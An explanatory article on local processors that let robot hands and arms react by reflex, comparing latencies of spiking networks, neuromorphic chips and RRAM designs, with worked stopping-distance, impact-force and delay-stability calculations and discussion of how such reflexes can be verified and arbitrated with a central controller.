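# Local AI processors that control robot limbs at reflex speed, and how far they can be verified

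## What is a limb processor, and how does it differ from central control?

A limb processor is a small computer in a robot's skin, hand, joint or leg that can command movement there without waiting for the robot's main computer. The main computer, or central controller, plans what the robot does, combines the data from all the sensors and supervises the limbs. Engineers call a movement a reflex when a limb processor commands it directly from local sensor signals, before the central controller has responded. They took the word from physiology, where it describes responses such as a person's fingers tightening on a slipping glass before the person notices the slip.

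Engineers build limb processors to react so quickly that a wrong reflex moves the limb before the central controller or a person nearby can intervene. Anyone who builds or buys such a robot therefore wants evidence beforehand that the processor will work correctly, and how much evidence is possible depends a good deal on the type of processor.

### A hand that grips too hard

Suppose a robot hand has closed slightly too far on a disposable plastic cup, and its grip force is still rising. *TactileReflex* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of cup as a test because it leaves little room for error. The cup weighs 3.5 to 5 grams, its wall is 0.3 to 0.5 mm thick, and the force that permanently crushes it is only slightly higher than the force that keeps it from slipping.

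Under central control, the signal from a squeeze travels to a central computer and back to the hand. Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand* (2025), the specification of a commercial hand with 20 motors, describes a typical set of parts. Sensors in the fingertips measure pressure 1,000 times a second (1 kHz). Electronics in the palm collect the readings and put them on the data bus, the shared line that carries messages between the hand and a PC. The PC computes a response and sends it back over the bus to a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, beside each motor. The microcontroller sets the motor drive, the circuit that supplies the motor's current. One round of sensing, computing and commanding is a control cycle. Shadow Robot's *Data Flow*, which traces these signals, shows a new force demand going to each motor every millisecond.

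A slow bus lengthens the control cycle. Shadow Robot's *EtherCAT Hand Released* (2013) reports that the same hand ran about 100 cycles a second on its previous bus and 1,000 on the replacement. On the faster bus, a PC running only a simple force rule could ease the grip within a few milliseconds, so central control is not inherently slow.

Central control becomes slow when the PC has a lot to compute. Many robots now take their commands from a policy, a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning (Zhang and Deng, 2026), puts one pass through a large policy at 50 to 300 ms. To keep the arm moving, the policy issues target positions in batches that cover half a second to two seconds, and the robot works through one batch while the policy computes the next. If something goes wrong in the middle of a batch,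 only the servo responds. This low-level loop drives each joint towards its target and cannot tell an intended contact from an obstacle. Its torque grows with the distance from the target until a limit trips or something gives way, in this case the cup.

On the local route, the same pressure reading goes to a processor in the finger or palm, which compares it with a limit and signals the motor drive to ease off. This happens without sending anything over the bus to the PC or running a policy. The central controller receives a message afterwards if the designers provided for it. The shorter delay matters because the grip force keeps rising until the motor responds. If it rises by 10 newtons a second (an invented figure), it increases by 2 newtons during a 200 ms delay and by 0.05 newtons during a 5 ms delay.

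Figures like these are latencies, the times from an event to a response, and they mean little unless one knows which event and which response were measured. In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026), the robot hand needed 20.4 ± 6 ms to detect a slip, and its control calculation took about 10 ms, which suggests a reaction in roughly 30 ms. In the trials, however, the data travelled in chunks, and the time from slip to grip response was 100 to 400 ms.

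A limb processor, in the sense used here, can change the target a motor works toward, so a chip does not qualify just by being near the motor. Shadow Robot's motor microcontrollers correct the motor's torque 5,000 times a second on their own, but the target torque comes from the PC. Feng and colleagues' software does change the target, intercepting the policy's gripper commands and correcting them from touch, but it runs on a workstation at about 12 cycles a second. It still kept the cup from permanent deformation in all five trials, while versions with part of the controller removed succeeded in one at most. For a cup, then, overriding the policy's commands seems to have mattered more than raw speed or the location of the chip, though a hard collision leaves less time to respond.

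### Fixed, trained and learning processors

The simplest limb processor is a fixed threshold circuit, which triggers a set movement when a signal exceeds a preset value. In *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025), City University of Hong Kong announced a robot skin in which intense or persistent pressure triggers a protective movement without central processing. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the trigger is a predefined pain threshold, and a robot arm wearing the skin recoiled when testers pressed too hard.

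A trained network replaces that line with a large set of numerical weights. *NeuroVLA*, a robot control system by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses such a network as its lowest layer. The group trained the network in advance on recorded demonstrations and kept it fixed afterwards; they list learning during use as future work. Nobody can read the rule from the weights, but the robot runs the same network that was tested.

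A processor with on-chip learning changes its own network while in use. *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* (University of Glasgow, 2022) describes an electronic skin whose hardware, spread across the skin, learns in this way and acts without first exchanging messages with a central processor. This learning can help the processor adapt to wear, new tools or a new user, but the network may change within days of being tested, so the test results may no longer apply.

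### The spiking neuron

Many of the trained and learning designs use a spiking neural network, a network whose units add up input over time and send a brief pulse when a threshold is reached. The standard unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Neuronal Dynamics' *Introduction*, a textbook chapter, builds it from two ingredients, a linear differential equation and a threshold for firing. In the form that EPFL, the Swiss technical university, teaches, the equation reads:

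τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and V_rest is the voltage it returns to when there is no input. I is the incoming current, which here represents pressure on the skin, and R is the membrane's resistance, which converts current into voltage. The time constant τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and V drops back.

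Take V_rest = 0, a threshold of 1, τ = 2 ms, and a steady press that makes R I equal to 1.1. A digital chip updating once a millisecond moves V halfway towards 1.1 at every step:

1. V = 0/2 + 0.55 = 0.55
2. V = 0.55/2 + 0.55 = 0.825
3. V = 0.825/2 + 0.55 = 0.9625
4. V = 0.9625/2 + 0.55 = 1.03, which is over the threshold, so the neuron fires and V returns to 0

A firmer press, with R I at 1.6, makes the neuron fire at the second step. A light press, with R I at 0.9, never makes it fire, because V levels off at 0.9. So the neuron filters out weak contact and turns stronger contact into earlier and more frequent pulses.

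Even this single unit shows two difficulties in checking such a network. First, its response depends on earlier touches. If one had left V at 0.8, the same press would have triggered a pulse at the second step instead of the fourth, so a network with frozen weights can respond differently to identical touches. Second, the timing of the pulse depends on how the equation is solved. The exact solution puts the pulse at about 4.8 ms, not 4 ms, because the one-millisecond step is an approximation. A chip that uses a different step, or an analogue circuit that uses none, will fire at a slightly different moment.

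*NeuroVLA* converts pulses into a motor command using a last layer of neurons that never fire. These neurons accumulate the pulses they receive, and a weighted sum of their voltages becomes the command. This smooths the pulses into a continuous movement.

Huo, Forni and Sepulchre (2025), in *A Neuromorphic Architecture for Scalable Event-Based Control*, give a more principled reason for building controllers from neuron-like units. Each unit responds passively below a threshold and produces a distinct event above it. A network of these units can make yes-or-no decisions and also regulate a movement smoothly, two jobs that control engineers usually split between separate designs. They add that every part of their circuit could in principle run as a simulation on a digital computer or as physical neuron-like hardware.

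### Which chips can run it

The hardware is the neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses and often keep memory and computation in the same place. A conventional chip's circuits work at every tick of a clock. A neuromorphic circuit, as IEEE Spectrum explains, often produces output only after enough input has arrived within a certain time, so it moves little data while nothing happens. This suits touch sensing, because most of a robot's skin touches nothing most of the time. It also suits a finger, which has little room for a battery or cooling. In *Neural reservoir control of a soft bio-hybrid arm* (2025), a spiking controller running on Loihi, Intel's research chip, used almost a hundredth of the energy of a non-spiking version on a standard processor, and controlled the soft arm about as well.

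Vendors make larger claims. Innatera, a Dutch company, told IEEE Spectrum that its Pulsar chip can have as little as a hundredth of the latency of conventional processors and use as little as a five-hundredth of the power. The company had in mind applications such as doorbells and presence sensors.

Neuromorphic systems are not necessarily fast, however. *GelNeuro* (2026) connects a touch sensor to a spiking chip without a host computer between them and draws only 19.6 milliwatts, but it collects 80 ms of signal before it identifies a texture. Spiking networks also don't need a special chip. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, describes a spiking network that estimated a drone's tilt and controlled its flight entirely on an ordinary microcontroller.

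Outside robotics, *Hardware-Matched Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time Purkinje Cell Spike Classification* (2026) reports a network that recognises the signals of one type of brain cell in 0.93 ms on a microcontroller with a built-in accelerator. The network's use of spikes did not make it faster. Processing only the spikes would have taken about 3,400 operations, but the accelerator was fast enough to do all 9,100 multiplications in that time. Collecting the signal took another 8.1 ms.

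### The human reflex, and where the likeness ends

Physiologists time reflexes by jerking a limb and recording the electrical activity of its muscles. Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou (2026), in *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*, give the usual sequence for the arm. The first response to a stretched muscle begins after 20 to 25 ms and runs through the spinal cord. A second begins at 50 ms and also involves the brain. Activity from about 100 ms onwards counts as voluntary, though *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* describes 100 ms as only the earliest of a wide range of starting times, and Zhang and Deng use 150 ms or more. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* gives similar stages for the hand, at about 25 to 50 ms and 50 to 70 ms. Zhang and Deng cite measurements in which grip force rises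 74 ± 9 ms after a held object starts to slip.

The spinal cord is only a loose analogy for a limb processor, though robot designers often use it. The human grip response, the counterpart of the cup example, may well pass through the cortex, in which case it is fast but not purely local. The nervous system also tunes its reflexes, including spinal ones, to the task. Torell and colleagues analysed two experiments, with 16 people in each, in which a motorised handle pushed the hand 3.5 cm just as the person was about to reach for a target. Even the earliest response varied somewhat with the load on the arm and the task, most clearly in the shoulder muscles, and the later responses depended strongly on where the person meant to reach. A threshold circuit with a preset limit does not adjust in this way, and it will loosen its grip on a full glass as readily as on an empty cup. Guo and colleagues,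 who name the parts of their system after the cortex, cerebellum and spinal cord, say they claim no one-to-one match with the anatomy.

### What it would mean to verify one

Verification means showing, by test, analysis or proof, that a system meets its specification, the document that sets its requirements. The *verification* entry in Electropedia, the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, requires the evidence to be objective. The specification for the gripping hand might include the requirement "when the force at any fingertip exceeds 5 newtons, closing torque shall fall to zero within 10 ms". An engineer can check whether the hand meets this requirement, but the check won't show whether 5 newtons is the wrong limit, or whether letting go is the wrong response when the hand is holding a pan of hot oil.

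Reflexes that protect people need stronger evidence that they work. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A force limit that keeps a robot hand from crushing plastic cups is only a convenience, but it becomes a safety function if the designers also rely on it to protect a person whose fingers are caught in the hand.

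The specification also has to cover disagreement. While the limb processor orders the fingers to open, the central controller may still be ordering them to close, and arbitration is the rule that decides which command reaches the motor. Feng and colleagues needed such a rule even among their own reflexes, since one tightens the grip against slipping and another loosens it against crushing. They made each loosening step larger than each tightening step, so when both fire in the same cycle the motor effort goes down. Between limb and centre, the usual division looks like this:

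| | Limb processor | Central controller |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | Signals from its own patch of skin, finger or joint | Signals from all limbs and cameras, plus the task and the plan |
| Delay from contact to new command | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | A few milliseconds for a simple rule on a fast bus; 50 to 300 ms or more if a large policy has to run |
| Who is told, and when | The central controller, once the movement has begun, and only if the design includes a report | The central controller issues the command, so it has a record before the limb moves |
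| What it can override | The central controller's current command to that limb | Later reflexes, by changing a threshold or switching the reflex off, where the design allows it |

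## What has been built, and how fast does it react?

Few of the systems that companies and laboratories describe as reflexes cover the whole path from contact to movement. By late 2026, a humanoid robot with a spiking controller had pulled back from real collisions, and a robot skin had made an arm recoil from pressure. A robot fingertip with a neuromorphic chip could recognise materials, but its makers had not reported that it commanded movement. The Australian company dorsaVi claimed the fastest reflex, at under a microsecond, based on an engineering analysis.

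The main technologies are a few years older. In 2020 researchers built a robot skin from memtransistors, electronic switches that also store information about earlier signals. In 2024 a spiking network on Intel's Loihi chip guided a robot arm through an insertion task.

### A robot that pulls back after a collision

Guo and colleagues give the fullest account of a working system. *NeuroVLA* controls a humanoid robot with two arms, which the group set to work on laboratory chores such as moving test tubes, pouring liquids and shaking flasks. The controller has three levels:

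1. A vision-language model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and a further network condenses its output into a short list of numbers that represents what the robot intends to do.
2. A "cerebellum" keeps a running summary of recent joint positions and forces, and uses it to adjust that intention.
3. A "spinal" spiking network turns the adjusted intention into movement.

The middle level can overrule the plan. If z is one of the numbers that encode the intention, the middle level replaces it with

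z′ = (1 + γ) × g × z + β

The network computes g, γ and β from recent joint and force readings. While the arm moves freely, γ and β can stay near 0 and g near 1, so the intention passes through almost unchanged. After a collision, γ can move to about −1, which brings the factor (1 + γ) close to 0. The original intention then drops out of the sum, and β supplies a backward movement. The network has to learn this rule in training, so the formula shows only that withdrawal is possible. Experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

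In the collision experiment, the robot met an unexpected obstacle while holding a fragile test tube. *NeuroVLA* recovered in 54.8% of cases. Four other robot policies (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and WorldVLA) never recovered, and often kept pushing along the blocked path. Guo and colleagues do not give the number of trials. If they scored each trial as a success or failure, the smallest number that yields 54.8% is 31, with 17 recoveries. With 31 trials, the true recovery rate could easily lie between about 38% and 71%.

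The comparison also does not show that spiking neurons or a local chip made the difference. *NeuroVLA* received force readings more than 200 times a second, while the other policies relied mainly on vision and had little chance of detecting the obstacle in time. A stronger baseline would have been an ordinary policy plus a simple rule that backs the arm off when the force jumps. The group proposes simulations that vary the feedback rate, the sensing delay and the spiking network separately. It also warns that a 54.8% success rate does not guarantee safety in general, which seems right, since the robot failed to recover from nearly half of its collisions.

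The paper reports three times that are easy to confuse. The loop through the vision-language model takes more than 200 ms. The withdrawal came less than 50 ms after the jump in force. One pass through the spiking network takes 2.19 ms.

The 2.19 ms covers only the spiking network, which runs on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. It excludes the time taken by the sensor, communication, motors and middle level, which runs on a graphics processor. The withdrawal bypasses the slow model but isn't fully local, because it needs the middle level. Currently, only the bottom level could be built into an arm as a limb processor.

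At 200 readings a second, up to 5 ms can pass between a collision and the next reading. The spiking network adds 2.19 ms, for a total of about 7 ms. If the withdrawal took anywhere near 50 ms, most of that time was spent on other steps. Another version of the paper puts the withdrawal at under 50 ms in one passage and under 20 ms in another, and the group lists an explicit measurement from sensing to movement as future work. The 50 ms figure is therefore probably a rough upper limit rather than a careful timing.

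The spiking network's chip ran at 20 MHz, which is slow by current standards, so the same design should run faster on a faster chip. At 20 MHz, 2.19 ms is about 43,800 clock ticks. Each pass used 0.87 millijoules, or about 0.4 watts during computation, not including the graphics processor's consumption.

Away from collisions, the middle level made the commanded movements smoother, reducing mean jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by 75.6%. In simulated tasks, particularly those with several phases, a spiking network that ran for several steps and kept its voltages did better than one limited to a single step. The kept voltages act as memory, which makes the network harder to test.

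*CBMC-V3* (Pang, Li and Zhao, 2025) describes a spiking controller for robot arms. Its five modules include a brainstem and a spinal cord.

### A skin that triggers the movement itself

The electronic skin from Hong Kong comes closer to a purely local reflex. Gao, Zhang and colleagues described it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025, according to City University of Hong Kong's research listing. The news site The Debrief reports that the skin has four layers, with a protective coating on top. In tests, the skin made a robot arm recoil, so it covers the whole path from contact to movement.

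City University of Hong Kong's announcement gives no reaction time for the skin. A single figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because the skin responds to pressure that is either intense or persistent. It could respond very quickly to a hard blow, but a lighter press counts as persistent only after it has lasted a while, so the designers may have intended a slow response to it. A useful specification would give separate times for a blow and a steady press, along with the pressure used in each.

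According to Koetsier's *Scientists Give Robots Skin With Pain Sensations And Human-Like Reflexes*, the skin's modules also constantly signal that they are working. When one stops signaling, the robot can locate the damage and someone can replace that section. Without this signal, the robot couldn't distinguish a dead patch of skin from one that nothing is touching, so the damage would go unnoticed until a collision.

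The signal cannot reveal every fault, since a module might keep transmitting after its pain threshold had drifted to twice the correct value. A missing signal also takes time to detect. If the modules reported once a second (a hypothetical interval), a reflex could be lost for up to a second before the robot detected the failure.

The university calls the skin a significant breakthrough. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin* (2025), a thesis from the same laboratory that covers a skin network for detecting pain and injury, describes its contributions as incremental. That seems more accurate, though a replaceable skin that reports its own damage would be useful for maintaining robots.

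### Chips that decide but have not yet moved anything

In October 2026 Innatera announced that its Pulsar chip was running in a robotic fingertip built by Analog Devices, a US chip company. Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026) summarises Innatera's account. The chip measures 2.8 by 2.6 mm and runs a spiking network of about 200 neurons. The network told paper, plastic, foam and wood apart with 98% accuracy as the finger moved across them. Innatera says the chip uses one twenty-fifth of the power of a conventional neural processor.

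Nexithon Technologies presents the fingertip as a way to correct a slipping grip inside the hand, but the task it reports is identifying materials. It does not mention the chip sending commands to a motor, or how long the chip takes to respond to a touch. Analog Devices also describes fingertip modules with built-in AI that interprets touch, for example by telling a grip on paper from a grip on an egg. A limb processor needs this sensing and classification, but the published evidence does not yet show these fingertips controlling a limb.

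Innatera's product page for the *Pulsar* chip advertises inference, meaning one pass through the network, in less than a millisecond. But the network first needs a signal to process, and a finger has to slide some way across a surface before the texture shows up in that signal. *GelNeuro*, the touch sensor with a spiking chip, collected 80 ms of signal for a similar task. If the fingertip needs anything like as long, its total time is far above a millisecond, however fast the chip is.

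An accuracy of 98% is good for sorting four materials, where guessing would give 25%, but it would be weak as a trigger for movement. A hand that relied on one such classification per second would make a mistake about once every 50 seconds on average, and could make them more often with materials the network was not trained on.

Innatera reports that, in a material-classification task, a network with a few thousand parameters used less than a milliwatt and matched the accuracy of an 80-million-parameter network that had run on graphics processors. A network that small fits in a robot's finger, and engineers can in principle examine it far more thoroughly than a large one. However, IEEE Spectrum lists four analogue cores on the chip alongside 12 digital ones, and analogue circuits vary from one chip to the next, which complicates verification.

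dorsaVi's claim is much bolder. The company sells wearable sensors that measure how people move, and in 2025 it licensed a new type of memory from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. That September it told the Australian stock exchange that a processor based on this memory could carry out a reflex decision in 0.8 microseconds or less. MT Newswires' *dorsaVi Says Reflex Platform Engineering Validation Confirms Potential for Biological-Grade Reflexes* (2025) reports a rise of more than 4% in its shares.

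The memory is resistive random-access memory (RRAM), in which each cell stores a number as an electrical resistance. When the cells hold a neural network's weights and the inputs arrive as voltages, the current through each cell is the voltage divided by the resistance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. The array therefore computes a weighted sum of the inputs in one physical step, without fetching the weights, which makes very fast inference plausible.

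According to SmallCaps, an Australian investment news site, dorsaVi evaluated a model of a small network with 128 inputs for touch and temperature, 32 hidden neurons and four outputs: release the grip, tighten it, stabilise the wrist, or recoil from heat. Such a network needs 128 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 4,224 multiplications, which fits the company's figure of more than 4,000 computations. MT Newswires attributes the 0.8-microsecond figure, and an energy use of 13 to 127 picojoules per reflex, to "engineering analysis". BiotechDispatch's *dorsaVi achieves breakthrough in robotic reflex intelligence* reports that the chairman, Gernot Abl, said dorsaVi had "proven" reflex-grade intelligence at sub-microsecond latency. dorsaVi's *Annual Report* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that the platform is aimed at reflexes of under a millisecond.

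Later announcements make it very unlikely that anyone had timed a finished chip, let alone a robot. In December 2025, dorsaVi was still tuning the materials and resistances of its memory cells (dorsaVi, 2025). Its March 2026 product roadmap listed the current sensor's neuromorphic capability as "none" and sub-millisecond processing as a feature of a future platform (dorsaVi, 2026). A millisecond is more than a thousand times as long as the figure from September. In June, converting its sensors into control nodes was still a future milestone (dorsaVi, 2026).

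RRAM-Info reports that the first chip to combine dorsaVi's RRAM with CMOS, the standard technology for transistor circuits, began tape-out in July 2026. Tape-out is when designers hand a finished layout to the factory. The factory has since begun work on the CMOS base. Hill reports in *dorsaVi Commences Silicon Fabrication of First RRAM-CMOS Validation Chip* that this is a 180-nanometre chip and that its tests will inform a later 22-nanometre version.

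The 0.8 microseconds is therefore most likely a calculated time for the arithmetic on a chip that did not yet exist. It may be partly based on measurements, since Campbell's *DorsaVi Advances Edge AI and Robotics Strategy with 22nm RRAM Tests* reports device-level tests on an earlier test chip. But tests of separate memory cells do not include reading an artificial skin, converting the signals or driving a motor.

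### Where the time goes

A robot's reaction time is the total time taken by a series of steps. The sensor takes its next reading, the processor recognises the event and decides on a response, and the command reaches the motor drive. The motor then builds up force, which stops the limb. The table lists figures from existing systems alongside a worked example in which an arm hits something and a limb processor brakes it.

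| Step | Figures from existing systems | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next reading | Up to 1 ms at 1 kHz; up to 5 ms at 200 readings a second | 1 ms |
| Recognise the event | A single reading for a threshold; about 20 ms for a slip; 80 ms for a texture | No extra time (threshold) |
| Decide | 0.0008 ms (dorsaVi, calculated); 2.19 ms (*NeuroVLA*'s spiking network); over 200 ms (its vision-language loop) | 2.19 ms |
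| Reach the motor drive | 0.2 ms if the drive updates 5,000 times a second; about 1 ms over a fast bus | 0.2 ms |
| Build up force | Depends on the motor | 2.5 ms (assumed) |
| Stop the limb | Depends on mass, speed and braking force | 20 ms |
| **Total** | | **About 26 ms** |

Robotiq (2026) sells gripper fingertips that check 1,000 times a second for micro-slips, the tiny movements that come before an object slides. Recognising a slip takes longer than the millisecond between readings, because a slip can resemble vibration or a change of grip, and the robot needs several readings to tell them apart. In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping*, this took about 20 ms. A reflex that uses a simple pressure threshold avoids this delay.

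The last step is ordinary mechanics. Suppose that the arm has an effective mass of 4 kg, which is the mass an obstacle would feel at the point of contact. It moves at 1 metre per second and brakes with a force of 200 newtons. The time t and the distance d that it needs to stop are

t = mv / F = 4 × 1 / 200 = 0.02 s, or 20 ms

d = mv² / 2F = 4 × 1² / (2 × 200) = 0.01 m, or 10 mm

A faster processor doesn't shorten the stopping time or distance. Only a lighter arm, a lower speed or a stronger brake can, and speed has the greatest effect, because doubling it doubles the stopping time and quadruples the distance. The braking force also takes time to build. If it rises evenly to 200 newtons over 5 ms, the arm stops 2.5 ms later and travels about 2.5 mm further.

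During every millisecond before the brake acts, the arm moves another millimetre. With the other steps held constant, the choice of processor has these effects:

| Who decides | Time to decide | Time until the arm stops | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language loop | 200 ms | 224 ms | 214 mm |
| Spiking network, as timed in *NeuroVLA* | 2.19 ms | 26 ms | 16 mm |
| RRAM processor, as calculated by dorsaVi | 0.0008 ms | 24 ms | 14 mm |

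Taking the decision away from the large model saves about 20 cm of arm travel, which could easily be the difference between a bump and an injury. Going from the spiking network to dorsaVi's processor makes the decision about 2,700 times faster, but it shortens the whole reaction by only about 8% and saves 2 mm. Much of the extra speed would go unused, because a sensor with 1,000 readings a second delivers new data only once a millisecond, and the processor could run its network 1,250 times in that interval. No processor could bring the whole reaction under a millisecond for an arm of this mass and speed.

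Very fast chips are easier to justify in fingers than in arms, because lighter parts take less time to stop. A fingertip with an effective mass of 50 grams moving at 0.1 metres per second needs only 1 ms to stop under a force of 5 newtons, so a 2 ms processor delay is longer than the braking time.

### Too late for the first impact

The stopping distances above assume that nothing but the brake slows the arm. If it has hit a person, the body pushes back as well. The simplest model treats the body as a spring. With a stiffness k of 50 newtons per millimetre (again an invented figure) and no braking at all, the force on the person peaks at

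F = v√(km) = 1 × √(50,000 × 4) ≈ 450 newtons

The force peaks (π/2)√(m/k), or about 14 ms, after first contact. Braking with the full 200 newtons from first contact would lower the peak to about 290 newtons. If braking starts 5 ms after contact, the peak would be about 380 newtons, and if it starts after 14 ms, the peak wouldn't change.

In a collision this stiff, a withdrawal that takes close to 50 ms, as *NeuroVLA*'s may, would come too late to reduce the first impact. It could still prevent a good deal of harm by keeping the arm from pressing on or trapping someone's hand against a table. Padding reduces the impact itself more than faster computing does. A cover that made the contact a quarter as stiff would cut the peak force to about 220 newtons, lower than even an instantaneous brake achieves. It would also delay the peak to 28 ms after contact, giving a reflex more time to act.

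## What changes when a limb acts before the central computer knows?

Local control shortens a robot's first reaction. It also lets the robot correct errors more forcefully, because the longer the delay, the less forcefully a controller can correct without overshooting. But the robot then has two controllers that can move the same limb, and the central one receives its information late.

### Why delay limits the strength of a correction

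Let x be an error, such as the amount by which a grip exceeds its target force. A simple controller shrinks the error at a rate proportional to its size, using a measurement that is d seconds old:

dx/dt = −K x(t − d)

K is the gain, the strength of the correction. Without any delay, a gain of 20 per second removes nearly two-thirds of an error in 50 ms. With a delay, the controller goes on correcting for d seconds after the error has gone. If the gain is too high, each overshoot is larger than the last. Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, give a general stability condition, which they credit to Hayes. For this loop it reduces to

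K d < π/2

Exactly at the limit, the error oscillates with a period of four times the delay. Each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, just enough to keep the oscillation going.

A central controller with a 50 ms delay therefore has to keep K below about 31 per second, while a limb processor with a 1 ms delay can go up to about 1,570. In practice both need to stay well below these limits, because a loop starts to oscillate noticeably before it becomes unstable. Zhao, Paine and colleagues (2015), in *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers*, put the start of noticeable oscillation at a phase margin (the extra lag a loop can take before it becomes unstable) of 50 degrees. For the simple loop, this lowers the limits to about 14 and 700 per second.

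The formula assumes one constant delay. Bernard and Crauste proved that if a controller responds to a fixed mixture of older and newer measurements, the loop is at least as stable as one with a single delay of the same average length. Their proof does not cover a delay that changes from one message to the next, as can happen on a busy data bus.

The simple loop also leaves out mass, friction and the motor's maximum force. A real joint keeps moving after the motor stops pushing, so its controller usually combines stiffness, which pulls the joint towards its target, with damping, which resists its motion. Zhao and colleagues delayed the stiffness and damping commands separately on a linear actuator. A 15 ms delay had little effect on stiffness, but the same delay in damping made the actuator unstable at high gain. Near the frequency where such a loop becomes unstable, damping makes up most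 of the command, so delaying it does more harm.

They then tested a wheeled robot base, artificially raising the round-trip delay of its central PC from 7 to 22 ms. Processors beside the wheels updated every 0.5 ms. Moving only the damping calculation to these processors raised the stiffness at which the base began to vibrate from 30 to 140 newtons per metre per kilogram, a 4.7-fold gain, and cut the position error by 62 to 65%. The simple formula, by contrast, predicts a 44-fold gain in stiffness from cutting the whole delay to 0.5 ms. With the PC's natural 7 ms delay, the advantage of moving the damping would probably have been smaller.

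The wheel processors damped the motion but did not choose where the base went, so they were not limb processors in the sense used here. The experiment is good evidence for local damping, but the case for local decisions depends more on how quickly a robot must respond to events its planner did not foresee.

### From Brooks's robots to layered-control theory

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed building a controller from the bottom up. The lowest layer only kept the robot from touching things. Once that worked, Brooks left it unchanged and added a layer that made the robot wander, with exploring and map-making planned for higher layers. A higher layer could replace a signal in a lower one with its own, but the lower layer kept running "unaware of the layer above it", so the robot still avoided obstacles if the higher layer was late.

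*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes how these robots sped around laboratories while older designs were still planning, but then reached a limit in what they could do. The most capable one, Herbert, fetched soda cans, but Gat knew of no record of it ever completing the task flawlessly. Gat quotes a critique by Hartley, who found that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a lower layer could force a redesign of the whole controller. Hartley also thought the low level should sometimes override the high one.

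In two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, the higher layers sent advice to the lower layers instead of replacing their signals. Both robots ran dozens of trials without failing, though on easier tasks than Herbert's. Several groups then developed much the same three-part design, with a fast feedback controller, a slow planner, and a sequencer between them that selects the controller's current behaviour and settings.

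In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024), Matni, Ames and Doyle describe a similar stack of decision-making, trajectory planning and feedback control. They find such layers in robots, power grids and the human body, and argue that engineers still combine them with little theory. One of their models shows why it helps to mix fast and slow layers. It builds on research into cycling, where reflexes deal with bumps while the rider uses vision to follow the trail, including *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019).

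Suppose that an error neither grows nor shrinks by itself, and that each bump can add up to 1 unit per time step. A reflex with a delay of T steps, sending R bits per step to the muscle or motor, can then keep the worst error down to

T + 1/(2^R − 1)

The delay costs a full unit per step, while each extra bit roughly halves the much smaller cost of coarse commands. For a bend in the trail that the rider sees far enough ahead, the delay drops out and only the second term remains. With invented figures for two kinds of nerve or wire, the worst errors are:

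| Path | Unforeseen bump | Bend seen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and coarse (1 step, 2 bits) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Slow and precise (10 steps, 10 bits) | 10.00 | 0.001 |

Using the fast path for bumps and the slow one for bends gives a total error of about 1.33, which is lower than the error from using either path for both. The model adds the two commands. This works because the reflex responds only to bumps and the planner only to bends. In a robot hand, though, both controllers may respond to the same pressure reading.

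Matni and colleagues also describe robots in which a planning layer calculates a safe velocity and a lower controller follows it. Their safety guarantee assumes that the controller follows that velocity closely. A reflex is designed to depart from the commanded movement, so the guarantee would not automatically extend to a robot with limb processors.

### When the central controller works from old information

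Gat describes an older version of the problem, in which the world changes while a robot is planning and the finished plan may no longer fit. An unexpected result partway through a plan can also make the remaining steps wrong. With limb processors, the robot's own limbs can move in ways the planner has not allowed for.

Suppose a policy takes 200 ms to compute its next batch of movements. Halfway through, the hand hits a shelf and a reflex pulls it back 30 mm. The new batch arrives 100 ms later, still based on the old position, and sends the hand into the shelf again. To avoid this, the limb processor has to report what it did and when, and the central controller has to discard any plan it began computing before the reflex.

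Old information can also make two controllers correct the same error. Suppose a hand is holding a glass with 8 newtons of force, the right force is 6 newtons, and the glass slips below 5 newtons:

1. At 0 ms, both controllers receive the reading of 8 newtons.
2. By 5 ms, the limb processor has loosened the grip by 2 newtons, to 6.
3. At 50 ms, the central controller finishes its own calculation from the original reading and orders the grip loosened by 2 newtons.
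4. The grip falls to 4 newtons and the glass slips.

Both calculations were correct for the reading each used. The central controller could avoid the error by ordering "hold at 6 newtons" instead of "loosen by 2". But such an order can cancel a newer reflex. If the glass had started to slip at 30 ms and the limb processor had tightened the grip to 7 newtons, the late order would loosen it back to 6.

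A better remedy is for the central controller to subtract whatever the limb has corrected since the reading, which here leaves 2 − 2 = 0. This only works if the limb's reports of its corrections arrive. The modules in Brooks's design sent messages without acknowledgement, and messages often got lost. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) reaches a related conclusion from theory, that a controller whose own parts have delays and sparse connections needs many signals running between those parts as well as from sensors to muscles.

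Double correction does not have to make a limb unstable. If both controllers act continuously and the limb's delay is small enough to ignore, the loop becomes

dx/dt = −K_L x(t) − K_C x(t − d)

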